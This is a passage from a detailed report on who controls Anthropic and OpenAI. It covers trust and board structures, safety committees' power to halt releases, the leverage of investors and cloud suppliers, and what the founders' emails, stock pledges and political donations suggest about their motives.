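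Shareholders can sue if someone breaks the trust agreement, but few own enough shares to do so. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The count excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. If Class A makes up two-thirds of the company, 10% of it is worth about $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google don't qualify through their Class N shares, which have no votes. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold.

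### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a commercial subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock. Under an earlier plan, it would mostly have distributed charitable grants and had little control over the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement gives stronger protection than the earlier plan.

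The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and both set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The Foundation keeps its power over who sits on the commercial company's board. On safety and security, those directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general 21 days before any major change to the Foundation's rights. It must also meet with them regularly and pay for outside experts if they want help judging a major decision.

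The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Anthropic has nothing comparable, and in most cases its trustees can't order a delay.

OpenAI's directors also have a stricter duty on paper. Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, so they could release a risky product to make money and still say they had weighed both. OpenAI's directors can't use shareholders' financial interests to justify a safety decision. If they do, two public officials can cite an agreement against them. Anthropic's trust is a private arrangement that mostly insiders and very large shareholders can enforce.

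The Foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, its 26% stake is worth about $222 billion. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $11 billion on paper that it could have spent on its charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they might reasonably see the loss as harm to the mission. Anthropic's trust loses no money when a delay reduces profits, because its Class T share has no economic rights.

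### Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. To remove a commercial director who had backed a dangerous release, the Foundation's board might have to vote against one of its own members. The directors who sit on both boards would also have approved the budget and heard the sales forecasts that made the release attractive. Aprill thinks they may mean well and still be swayed, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

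Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. In 2025 the committee's other three members also sat on the commercial company's board, so they were less independent of the business than he was.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, where he has a vote, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Christiano is among the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and led work on it at OpenAI until 2021. He can follow what the commercial directors hear from management and raise concerns with the Foundation. His appointment does more to inform the Foundation than to change the balance of votes, because he can't vote on the commercial board's decisions and, as one Foundation director, can't remove anyone alone.

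Christiano was also one of the first five trustees at Anthropic, a role he left in 2024. None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' experience in health, security, economics and physics fits that description. They would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

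### When a chief executive wants to release a dangerous model

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate. If both are satisfied, the company can usually release the model without a vote of the board or the trust, even if its safety staff consider the model dangerous. The staff and the chief executive would know of the problem first, because Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers.

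The policy has one important exception, which applies when management justifies a release largely by claiming that other companies' AI already creates much of the risk and Anthropic's model adds relatively little. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report, and either can stop the release by refusing. The trust has no such veto if management argues instead that its safeguards are good enough. Whether the trust has a veto can therefore depend on who decides which argument the release really rests on. Sharma asks who makes sure that management gets the required approvals before it goes ahead.

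Ordinarily, the safety staff would need to reach the board. The members of its safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. If they shared the staff's concern, they could take it to the full board, and a majority could tell the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him if he refused. No rule appears to guarantee that the board gets to decide. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board on such a release.

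If the directors stopped the release, the founders could use their 50.1% to replace three of them, but not the four whom the trust elects. To replace those four, they would have to persuade the trustees or win the employees' support for changing the trust. Either would probably take longer than the launch delay. If the directors failed to act, the trustees could replace their four with people who would stop the release, but the model might already be on sale by then.

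At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release without dismissing anyone or winning a vote of the commercial board. But the committee has to learn of the danger in time, and a chief executive could delay its decision by withholding the staff's warnings, though the Foundation has two people, Kolter and Christiano, who don't depend on the business for their seats.

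Shareholders can't replace the committee's members, but the Foundation's board could, and many of its directors also run the commercial company. They might decide that the committee had been too cautious and appoint other people to it. Two attorneys general would be watching, and the directors could be accused of putting profit ahead of safety, which the agreement forbids. But legal power has failed at OpenAI before. The nonprofit's directors had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and most of them lost their seats soon after they did.

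OpenAI can stop a release more directly, because one committee has the power to do it. Anthropic's trustees are harder for management to replace, but they usually have to act through directors. OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger for stopping a single dangerous model, provided the committee is willing to use its power. Anthropic's may do better against slow pressure over many years, because the trustees, who choose most of its directors, gain nothing from the company's growth.

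A company must also be able to afford a delay. Sharma suggests that boards plan for a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 30, or about $17 billion per 90 days on average. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could cover those commitments through several 90-day delays even if it earned nothing during them. Lack of cash would therefore be a poor excuse for rushing a release in 2026, although the founders and employees might still dislike a delay's effect on the share price.

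### Criticisms, replies and the record

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about how independent the trustees are. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and noted that they hold no equity. Shah is the only one of the first five who remains, so the founders' direct influence over the membership has faded. They may still have indirect influence, because trustees tend to pick people they already respect and the founders helped select the first ones.

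On the founders' votes, Anthropic's filing describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Since they also run the company, Anthropic is in effect asking shareholders to trust their judgment. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the governance plan in October.

Critics also complained for years about secrecy. As late as October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the regulator four days later, which answers much of that complaint. The trustees have also begun to address the public, through a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The board's votes and the trustees' private advice to the company remain confidential.

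OpenAI has responded to worries about its overlapping boards by keeping Kolter off the commercial board and giving Christiano no vote on it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company like OpenAI governs itself, since the law does not require it to publish much. The agreement with California is public, so people can read what powers the committee has, but they can't see how it uses them.

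Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have overruled management on a release. For the trust, this is weak evidence either way, because it gained the right to elect a majority only in February 2026 and one of its seats was empty for much of the time since. The committee is older. In late 2025 Kolter said it could ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company had dealt with a risk, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

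## What investors and suppliers can influence without votes

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but can't elect any directors. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, but the OpenAI Foundation picks the board. All three can still influence the two companies, because training AI models takes more money and computing power than a young company has, and few suppliers can provide enough.

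### Seven kinds of pressure

A backer can refuse to join the next funding round. This hurts most when the company is short of cash, since other investors will suspect that the backer knows something bad. SoftBank, Masayoshi Son's investment company, wrote such a threat into its contract with OpenAI. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI wanted to restructure anyway, so the condition mainly added a deadline. A company can protect itself by raising money early and from many investors. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, so no single investor could have left it short of cash by refusing to invest.

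Investors in private companies also negotiate consent rights, which let them block a sale of the company or the issue of new shares that rank ahead of theirs. They can withhold consent until they get something in return. The company can escape these rights by buying the investors out or by going public, which ends most of them.

Information rights are a less visible source of influence. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff at the US competition regulator, used internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to September 2024. It found that at least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and one saw weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Redactions usually hide which company did what. An AI company can insist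 that people who see its secrets don't work on competing products, but it will struggle to check that they comply.

A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but can't vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while regulators were examining the partnership. Directors may hesitate to criticize a large backer in front of its observer, though they can ask the observer to leave for sensitive discussions.

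Exclusive cloud contracts restrict where an AI company can run and sell its models. FTC staff read one contract that effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it. The cloud company can threaten to enforce such a term, and the developer can offer to buy more cloud services if the cloud company drops it.

A supplier can also give scarce chips to someone else. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX's AI arm. After the first few months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk, who controls a direct competitor, could then withdraw a large block of Anthropic's computing power. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in revenue if he did. Anthropic's best protection is to use several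 kinds of chip, although software written for one often needs rewriting for another.

Finally, a backer can hire a company's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most employees of Inflection, a startup it had invested in, and paid to license its technology. It had also offered to hire OpenAI's employees during that company's crisis in November 2023. Companies mostly try to keep employees by giving them stock that they earn over several years, because California, where many of them work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Anthropic employees who leave for a rival also lose their special voting stock, Rijo reports, but that stock has no cash value.

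### Microsoft and OpenAI need each other

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 and has rights to much of its technology. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." Such rights can protect an investor in a dispute with the company that would ruin an investor without them.

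OpenAI has since negotiated more freedom from Microsoft. In the 2025 restructuring, it promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts. OpenAI has also agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). In April 2026, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud.

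Microsoft has reason to compromise, because cutting OpenAI off would damage its own growth and the value of its stake. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6.0 billion at the end of that year, equal to about three months of sales, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. In the next quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or 11%, of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business alone is far larger, at around 70%, according to an analysis in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

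### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock, so their influence comes from contracts. The figures in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*.

| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Money invested | What Anthropic has agreed to pay |
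|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Broadcom | 0.09% | $1 billion in November 2026 | About $125.2 billion in equipment rent over five years |
| Microsoft | Total not disclosed | $1 billion in November 2026, besides earlier purchases | At least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |

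Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft these minimum sums even if it uses less computing power. Except for some undelivered Microsoft capacity, it can leave the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem, so it can't threaten to take its existing business elsewhere. It can still bargain over new orders, which all three want.

Amazon and Google have also promised Anthropic money if it meets certain conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their contracts. Google offered up to $20 billion through 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in other computing contracts. Google's share purchase in November reduced that to about $10 billion. A chief executive who wanted to slow growth for safety reasons might lose some of this money. Anthropic could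 probably manage without it because it has so much cash.

Amazon has also lent Anthropic money that converts into shares. If a loan reaches maturity unconverted, Amazon can subtract it from payments it owes Anthropic. This is less threatening than it looks, because Amazon would give up more than $120 billion by taking cash instead of stock. Cape Fear Advisors put the conversion price at about $3.37 a share, against an offer price of $83. A contractual cap of 12% limits how fast Amazon can convert, and Amazon chose not to waive it. Amazon already has 14.6% of the shares in issue, so the contract evidently measures the cap against a wider count of shares.

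A cloud company's position between Anthropic and Anthropic's customers may matter more. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies bill those customers, keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices, while selling competing models of their own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may give computing power to "competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she led the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. Still, a cloud company that mistreated Anthropic would hurt its own investment, which is worth roughly $150 billion.

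### When the investment comes back as sales

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns $10 billion of stock, but its cash has fallen by only $3 billion. The AI company gets chips it might not otherwise have been able to afford. Both companies do well if the AI company earns enough from its own customers, but if it fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large customer.

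Google's case is similar. It put $10 billion into Anthropic in November, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $1.4 billion a month, so an equal sum will return to Google in a little over seven months. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's own equipment and can't take as cash. Rijo reports that Broadcom charges 9% interest, which it adds to the debt, and 13% during a breach. The loan could cover about a third of the rent in the table.

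One cloud company has said publicly that separate teams handle its investments and its cloud contracts. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. This makes the supplier less dependent on the partnership than its partner is, but only while others want the capacity. In a general AI slump, the supplier would be left with idle data centers and shares that had lost value.

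Anthropic would find its suppliers' computing power much harder to replace than their money. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion, in its public offering, and that seven suppliers had bought another $26 billion in a private sale. The public offering would have gone ahead without the suppliers' purchase.

Outsiders can see only part of these arrangements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships. Each side named the other in only four of them.

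### Jensen Huang's chips and Masayoshi Son's fortune

Nvidia paid $10 billion for 0.91% of Anthropic. Votes from so small a stake would hardly matter, but Nvidia can decide which customers get its newest chips first. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia has less leverage over it than over a company with no alternative.

Dario Amodei has shown some independence from Nvidia in public. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, he said at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for such sales. Nvidia still went ahead with the investment. One speech doesn't show how either man behaves in negotiations over chips.

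Son has much more to lose on OpenAI. In February 2026 SoftBank said that a new $30 billion commitment would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. That stake would be worth about $111 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Son owns about 30% of SoftBank, so his indirect share is roughly $33 billion, before subtracting SoftBank's debts. SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares in 2025 and borrowed heavily in 2026 to help pay for the investment.

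In early 2025, Son could credibly threaten to withhold money from OpenAI. The threat would be less credible now, because publicly refusing to fund the company would lower the value of what he already owns. OpenAI also has less reason to fear losing his money, since other investors have joined. But a backer who has borrowed against one company's success may press it to grow quickly or to list its shares, even when its managers would rather wait.

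### Backers who worry about AI

Anthropic's first investors included people who gave money to AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led its $124 million round in 2021 and became a board observer. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Anthropic released Claude that same month and kept training larger models. Tallinn may have influenced the company's safety work in private, but he did not get the pause he wanted, despite his investment and observer seat.

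Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supports research on AI risk. In 2025 he moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. He gave up any personal profit from those shares, but his charitable work can still gain if their price rises. Moskovitz's influence on AI companies probably comes more from the researchers and policy groups he funds than from his shares.

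### What happened to FTX's shares

The largest early backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 he and his companies put in about $500 million of a $580 million funding round. Amodei later told the newsletter Big Technology that he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had paid for investments with customers' deposits. He denied stealing, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he appealed.

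FTX's bankruptcy estate took over the shares, which by then made up about 8% of Anthropic. It needed cash to repay customers and had no reason to care about Anthropic's mission. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the shares carried no votes and that Dario and Daniela Amodei could object to buyers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* incorrectly gives $884 million as the price of the whole stake.

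Anthropic therefore never had to remove a convicted fraudster from its board or fight his creditors for control. The non-voting shares worked as Amodei intended, but Anthropic still depended on Bankman-Fried for 86% of the round. It was also lucky that FTX had already paid. If Bankman-Fried had promised the money in yearly installments, his arrest could have left the company short of cash. Much of the money Amazon and Google have yet to pay depends on future conditions, so trouble at either company could harm Anthropic more than Bankman-Fried's arrest did.

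### Money from the Gulf

A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was the largest buyer in the estate's first sale, paying about $500 million. Anthropic therefore had a Gulf investor before its leaders decided to seek one. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

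Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centers in the Gulf, which he thought could give authoritarian governments power over the technology itself. He wanted purely financial investments, but recognized that an investor without votes can gain "soft power" from the expectation that it will invest again in the next round. His answer was for Anthropic to take what money it could get without conditions and refuse if an investor asked for more.

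Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Critics fairly pointed out that Amodei had warned about authoritarian states gaining from AI and then helped some of them profit from it. He replied that competitors would take the money and pull ahead, but that argument could justify almost any investor. It was also stronger in 2025, when Anthropic depended on private rounds, than it is now that the company can sell shares to the public.

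## What motives the owners state and what their actions show

Dario Amodei argued in a memo that Anthropic would fall behind if it refused Gulf money. He may have believed it, but a chief executive who cared only about profit could have written the same memo. Most public explanations from people who run AI companies are weak evidence of motive for the same reason. Their actions are better evidence, especially when they involve a sacrifice.

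### Six motives in their holders' words

Founders rarely say in public that they want to be rich. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, wrote in his private journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A judge quoted the line in January 2026 when she sent Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to trial (Fortune, 2026).

Musk was more open about wanting control. In September 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and its founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote in an email that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI (2024) published the email.

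Another motive is fear that the wrong people will build the technology first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

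Amodei emphasizes catastrophic risk. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regards technological progress itself as a moral good. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

National competition comes up in many of these arguments. Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China because he sees "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", as he wrote in a January essay (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In 2017 Musk read that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and told his co-founders that this might be another reason to change course.

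Most owners have more than one motive. Amodei fears AI, wants democracies to build it first, and thinks it could cure most major diseases within ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### How an act can reveal a motive

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why some signals are believable. A signal is informative when it costs less to people who have the quality in question than to people who are faking it. The same reasoning works for motives. To compare two of them, an observer asks how likely the act would be under each:

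odds after the act = odds before × (chance of the act under motive A ÷ chance under motive B)

Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about money, and the founder then delays a profitable product for six months. If 40% of safety-minded founders and 10% of money-minded ones would do that, the odds that the founder is safety-minded rise from 1:1 to 4:1. If the founder instead writes an essay about safety, and 90% of safety-minded founders and 80% of money-minded ones would do the same, the odds rise only to 9:8. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the method can rank evidence but can't measure a person's sincerity.

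Revenue growth is weak evidence for any particular motive. Training AI models costs billions of dollars, so an owner who wanted to prevent a catastrophe or beat China would pursue customers about as hard as one who wanted to get rich.

| Motive | What it predicts | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | They take the best-paid option and keep their shares | Brockman kept a stake worth about $30 billion, but early OpenAI staff accepted lower pay than rivals offered |
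| Control | They give up money to keep votes, or leave if they can't have them | Musk left OpenAI and later declined its stock; Anthropic's founders pledged most of their shares and kept half of the votes |
| Fear of a rival | They help a competitor to that rival, even for no return | Musk gave $38 million to a nonprofit meant to counter Google |
| Reducing catastrophic risk | They accept delay or regulation, even alone | Anthropic supports regulation and admits outside evaluators, but most of its proposed slowdown depends on others |
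| Belief in progress | They oppose limits on AI even when limits would make them money | Andreessen paid to fight AI regulation, which also helps his investments |
| National competition | They refuse profitable foreign business | Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies but took Gulf investment |

In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, which Amodei has said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Profit-seeking alone is a poor explanation for this decision, but either patriotism or a wish to keep Claude away from Chinese competitors would explain it well.

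### The founders' emails, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI published some of these emails to defend itself against Musk, and others became public through his lawsuit. Each side chose the passages that helped it, so the full messages are more useful than either side's summary.

OpenAI's founders probably wanted more than money. The early pay negotiations are good evidence of this because they involve real offers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small holding in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. Facebook had verbally offered one of the team about $1.25 million a year. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and received no shares.

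Musk's statements about control of AI are harder to reconcile with his actions. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". In September 2017 he was negotiating to become chief executive of a for-profit OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who relayed messages between him and the other negotiators, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the company.

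He did say that his control would "change quickly", which OpenAI omits from its summary of the email. He wanted to appoint four directors and give the other founders three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the seats, his "min comfort level". But all except one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new member, so his four appointees could have kept the board at seven and retained their majority.

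Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk in a September 20 email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* carries an AP account of the email. They admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and wrote, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

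Musk ended the negotiations within ten minutes. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he needed full control because he had suffered from lacking it before. OpenAI also says that he turned down its stock several times after 2018. OpenAI is not a neutral source for these claims. If Musk had mainly wanted money for Mars, he should have taken the stock. He may have refused it because he had little interest in owning part of a company he couldn't run, or because he thought it wrong to profit from a charity.

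Brockman's journal from November 2017 can also support either side. He wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of a secret plan. OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining why he should refuse to make the promise, and that he never made it. Brockman wanted to be rich, but he also worried about doing wrong. On the same day as that entry, he wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

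At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't donated most of it to the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle who had the better motives.

Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". But in June 2015 he proposed that just five people should decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technology founders.

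### Musk's bid for OpenAI and his demand at Tesla

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer. Musk's lawyers had told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped its conversion and preserved the charity's mission. This condition could show that he cared about the mission, but stopping the conversion would also have hurt a competitor of his company xAI, because OpenAI's investors wanted the conversion. OpenAI later called the offer a "sham bid" in a countersuit. Musk's lawyer said that if the charity was going to give up its assets, it should get a fair price.

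The bid is weak evidence of Musk's motives, because he could expect OpenAI to refuse and had left himself a way to withdraw. His handling of his own company, xAI, is better evidence. He set it up as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, according to records that CNBC reported the following year. About ten weeks before that May, he had first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. OpenAI also told the court that Musk, in sworn answers, named Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as someone he had talked to about the bid, though Zuckerberg didn't join it. Approaching Zuckerberg would be inconsistent with a fear that a technology giant would control AI.

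In January 2024, when Elon Musk owned about 13% of Tesla, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes. He wanted "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he wrote, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He had reduced his stake by selling Tesla shares, partly to buy Twitter. In October 2025 he told investors he worried that he might build a "robot army" and then lose his position. The next month, shareholders approved a pay package that could raise his stake to 25% or more.

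Musk had already named 25 percent in 2017 as the least influence he could accept, and at SpaceX he shows no sign of wanting others to be able to overturn his decisions. The figure therefore looks more like his minimum than his ideal. His threat to build AI outside Tesla doesn't prove that he put control above money, because he owned a larger share of xAI than of Tesla and could have profited from the move.

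### Altman's missing shares and the Anthropic founders' pledges

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job because he loved it. He received no stock in the October 2025 restructuring either. Few chief executives would accept that, and a simple desire for money doesn't explain it. But he already had more than $1 billion from other investments, so another billion would have changed his life much less than Brockman's in 2017. He also remained chief executive, a position Brockman and Sutskever had noticed he wanted. Going without shares strengthened his claim to be a disinterested director of a nonprofit.

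His lack of stock makes some of his later decisions harder to interpret. When he put off OpenAI's share sale in September 2026, citing safety, the delay mainly affected employees, investors and the Foundation, since he had no shares of his own.

If Anthropic's seven founders keep their pledge to donate 80% of their stock, each will give away about $16 billion at the offer price and keep $4 billion. That would be strong evidence against personal consumption as their main motive, but the pledge costs them nothing until they donate. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman have made a similar promise by signing the Giving Pledge, a public but unenforceable commitment to donate at least half of one's wealth.

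The founders have made no such promise about their votes, which barely shrink as they give stock away. They are therefore giving up money, which they need least because nobody can easily spend $20 billion, and keeping the power to choose directors and decide most shareholder votes. Someone who feared that investors would make Anthropic reckless would do this, and so would someone who wanted power. Zuckerberg's history is similar. In 2015 he promised 99% of his Facebook shares to charitable and related work, and the next year the company announced a plan, later abandoned, to issue non-voting stock.

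Giving up some of the votes would be more informative. The founders could, for example, accept a ten-year sunset provision for their special share.

### What they spent on politics

In the United States, a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. The Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that the donors are buying favorable policy. The total includes money from donors on both sides of the argument over regulation.

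Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman and his wife promised $50 million, but *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that they won't give it all. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

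Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave a related nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026. Sledge adds that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it goes to elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because the money can free other donors' money for elections.

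The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. They spent $21.3 million for and against him, by Sledge's count. Public First spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

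These donations show which policies the donors want more clearly than why they want them. Andreessen would oppose AI regulation whether he believed his manifesto or thought only of his firm's investments. The Brockmans' and Amodei's gifts were also too small relative to the donors' wealth to prove deep conviction. The Brockmans' $25 million was less than 0.1% of a $30 billion stake, and Amodei's $1 million was about 0.005% of his Anthropic stock at the offer price.

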